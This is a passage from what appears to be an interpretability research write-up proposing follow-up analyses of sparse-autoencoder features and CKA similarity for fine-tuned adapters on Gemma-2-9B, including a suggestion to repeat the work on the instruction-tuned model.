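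- **A sparse fit with Gemma Scope's directions.** A search could look for the few decoder directions that best reproduce each change, with negative weights allowed. If about 30 were enough to match the new SAE's error, the changes would need no new directions. The same search with random directions would provide the baseline.
- **Subtracting codes instead of activations.** Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on both full activations and then taking the difference between the codes. This keeps the inputs normal and allows features to become weaker, but it combines the errors of two reconstructions.
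- **CKA without outliers.** Debiased CKA, recomputed without the tokens that have the largest activations, would show whether the high scores in late layers depend on a few extreme values. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text when they trained Gemma Scope.

Prasanth K could not check whether any of the new latents affect behaviour, because the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts. That check would need a different adapter. Prasanth K proposes repeating the work on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, whose behaviour differs clearly from the base model's.
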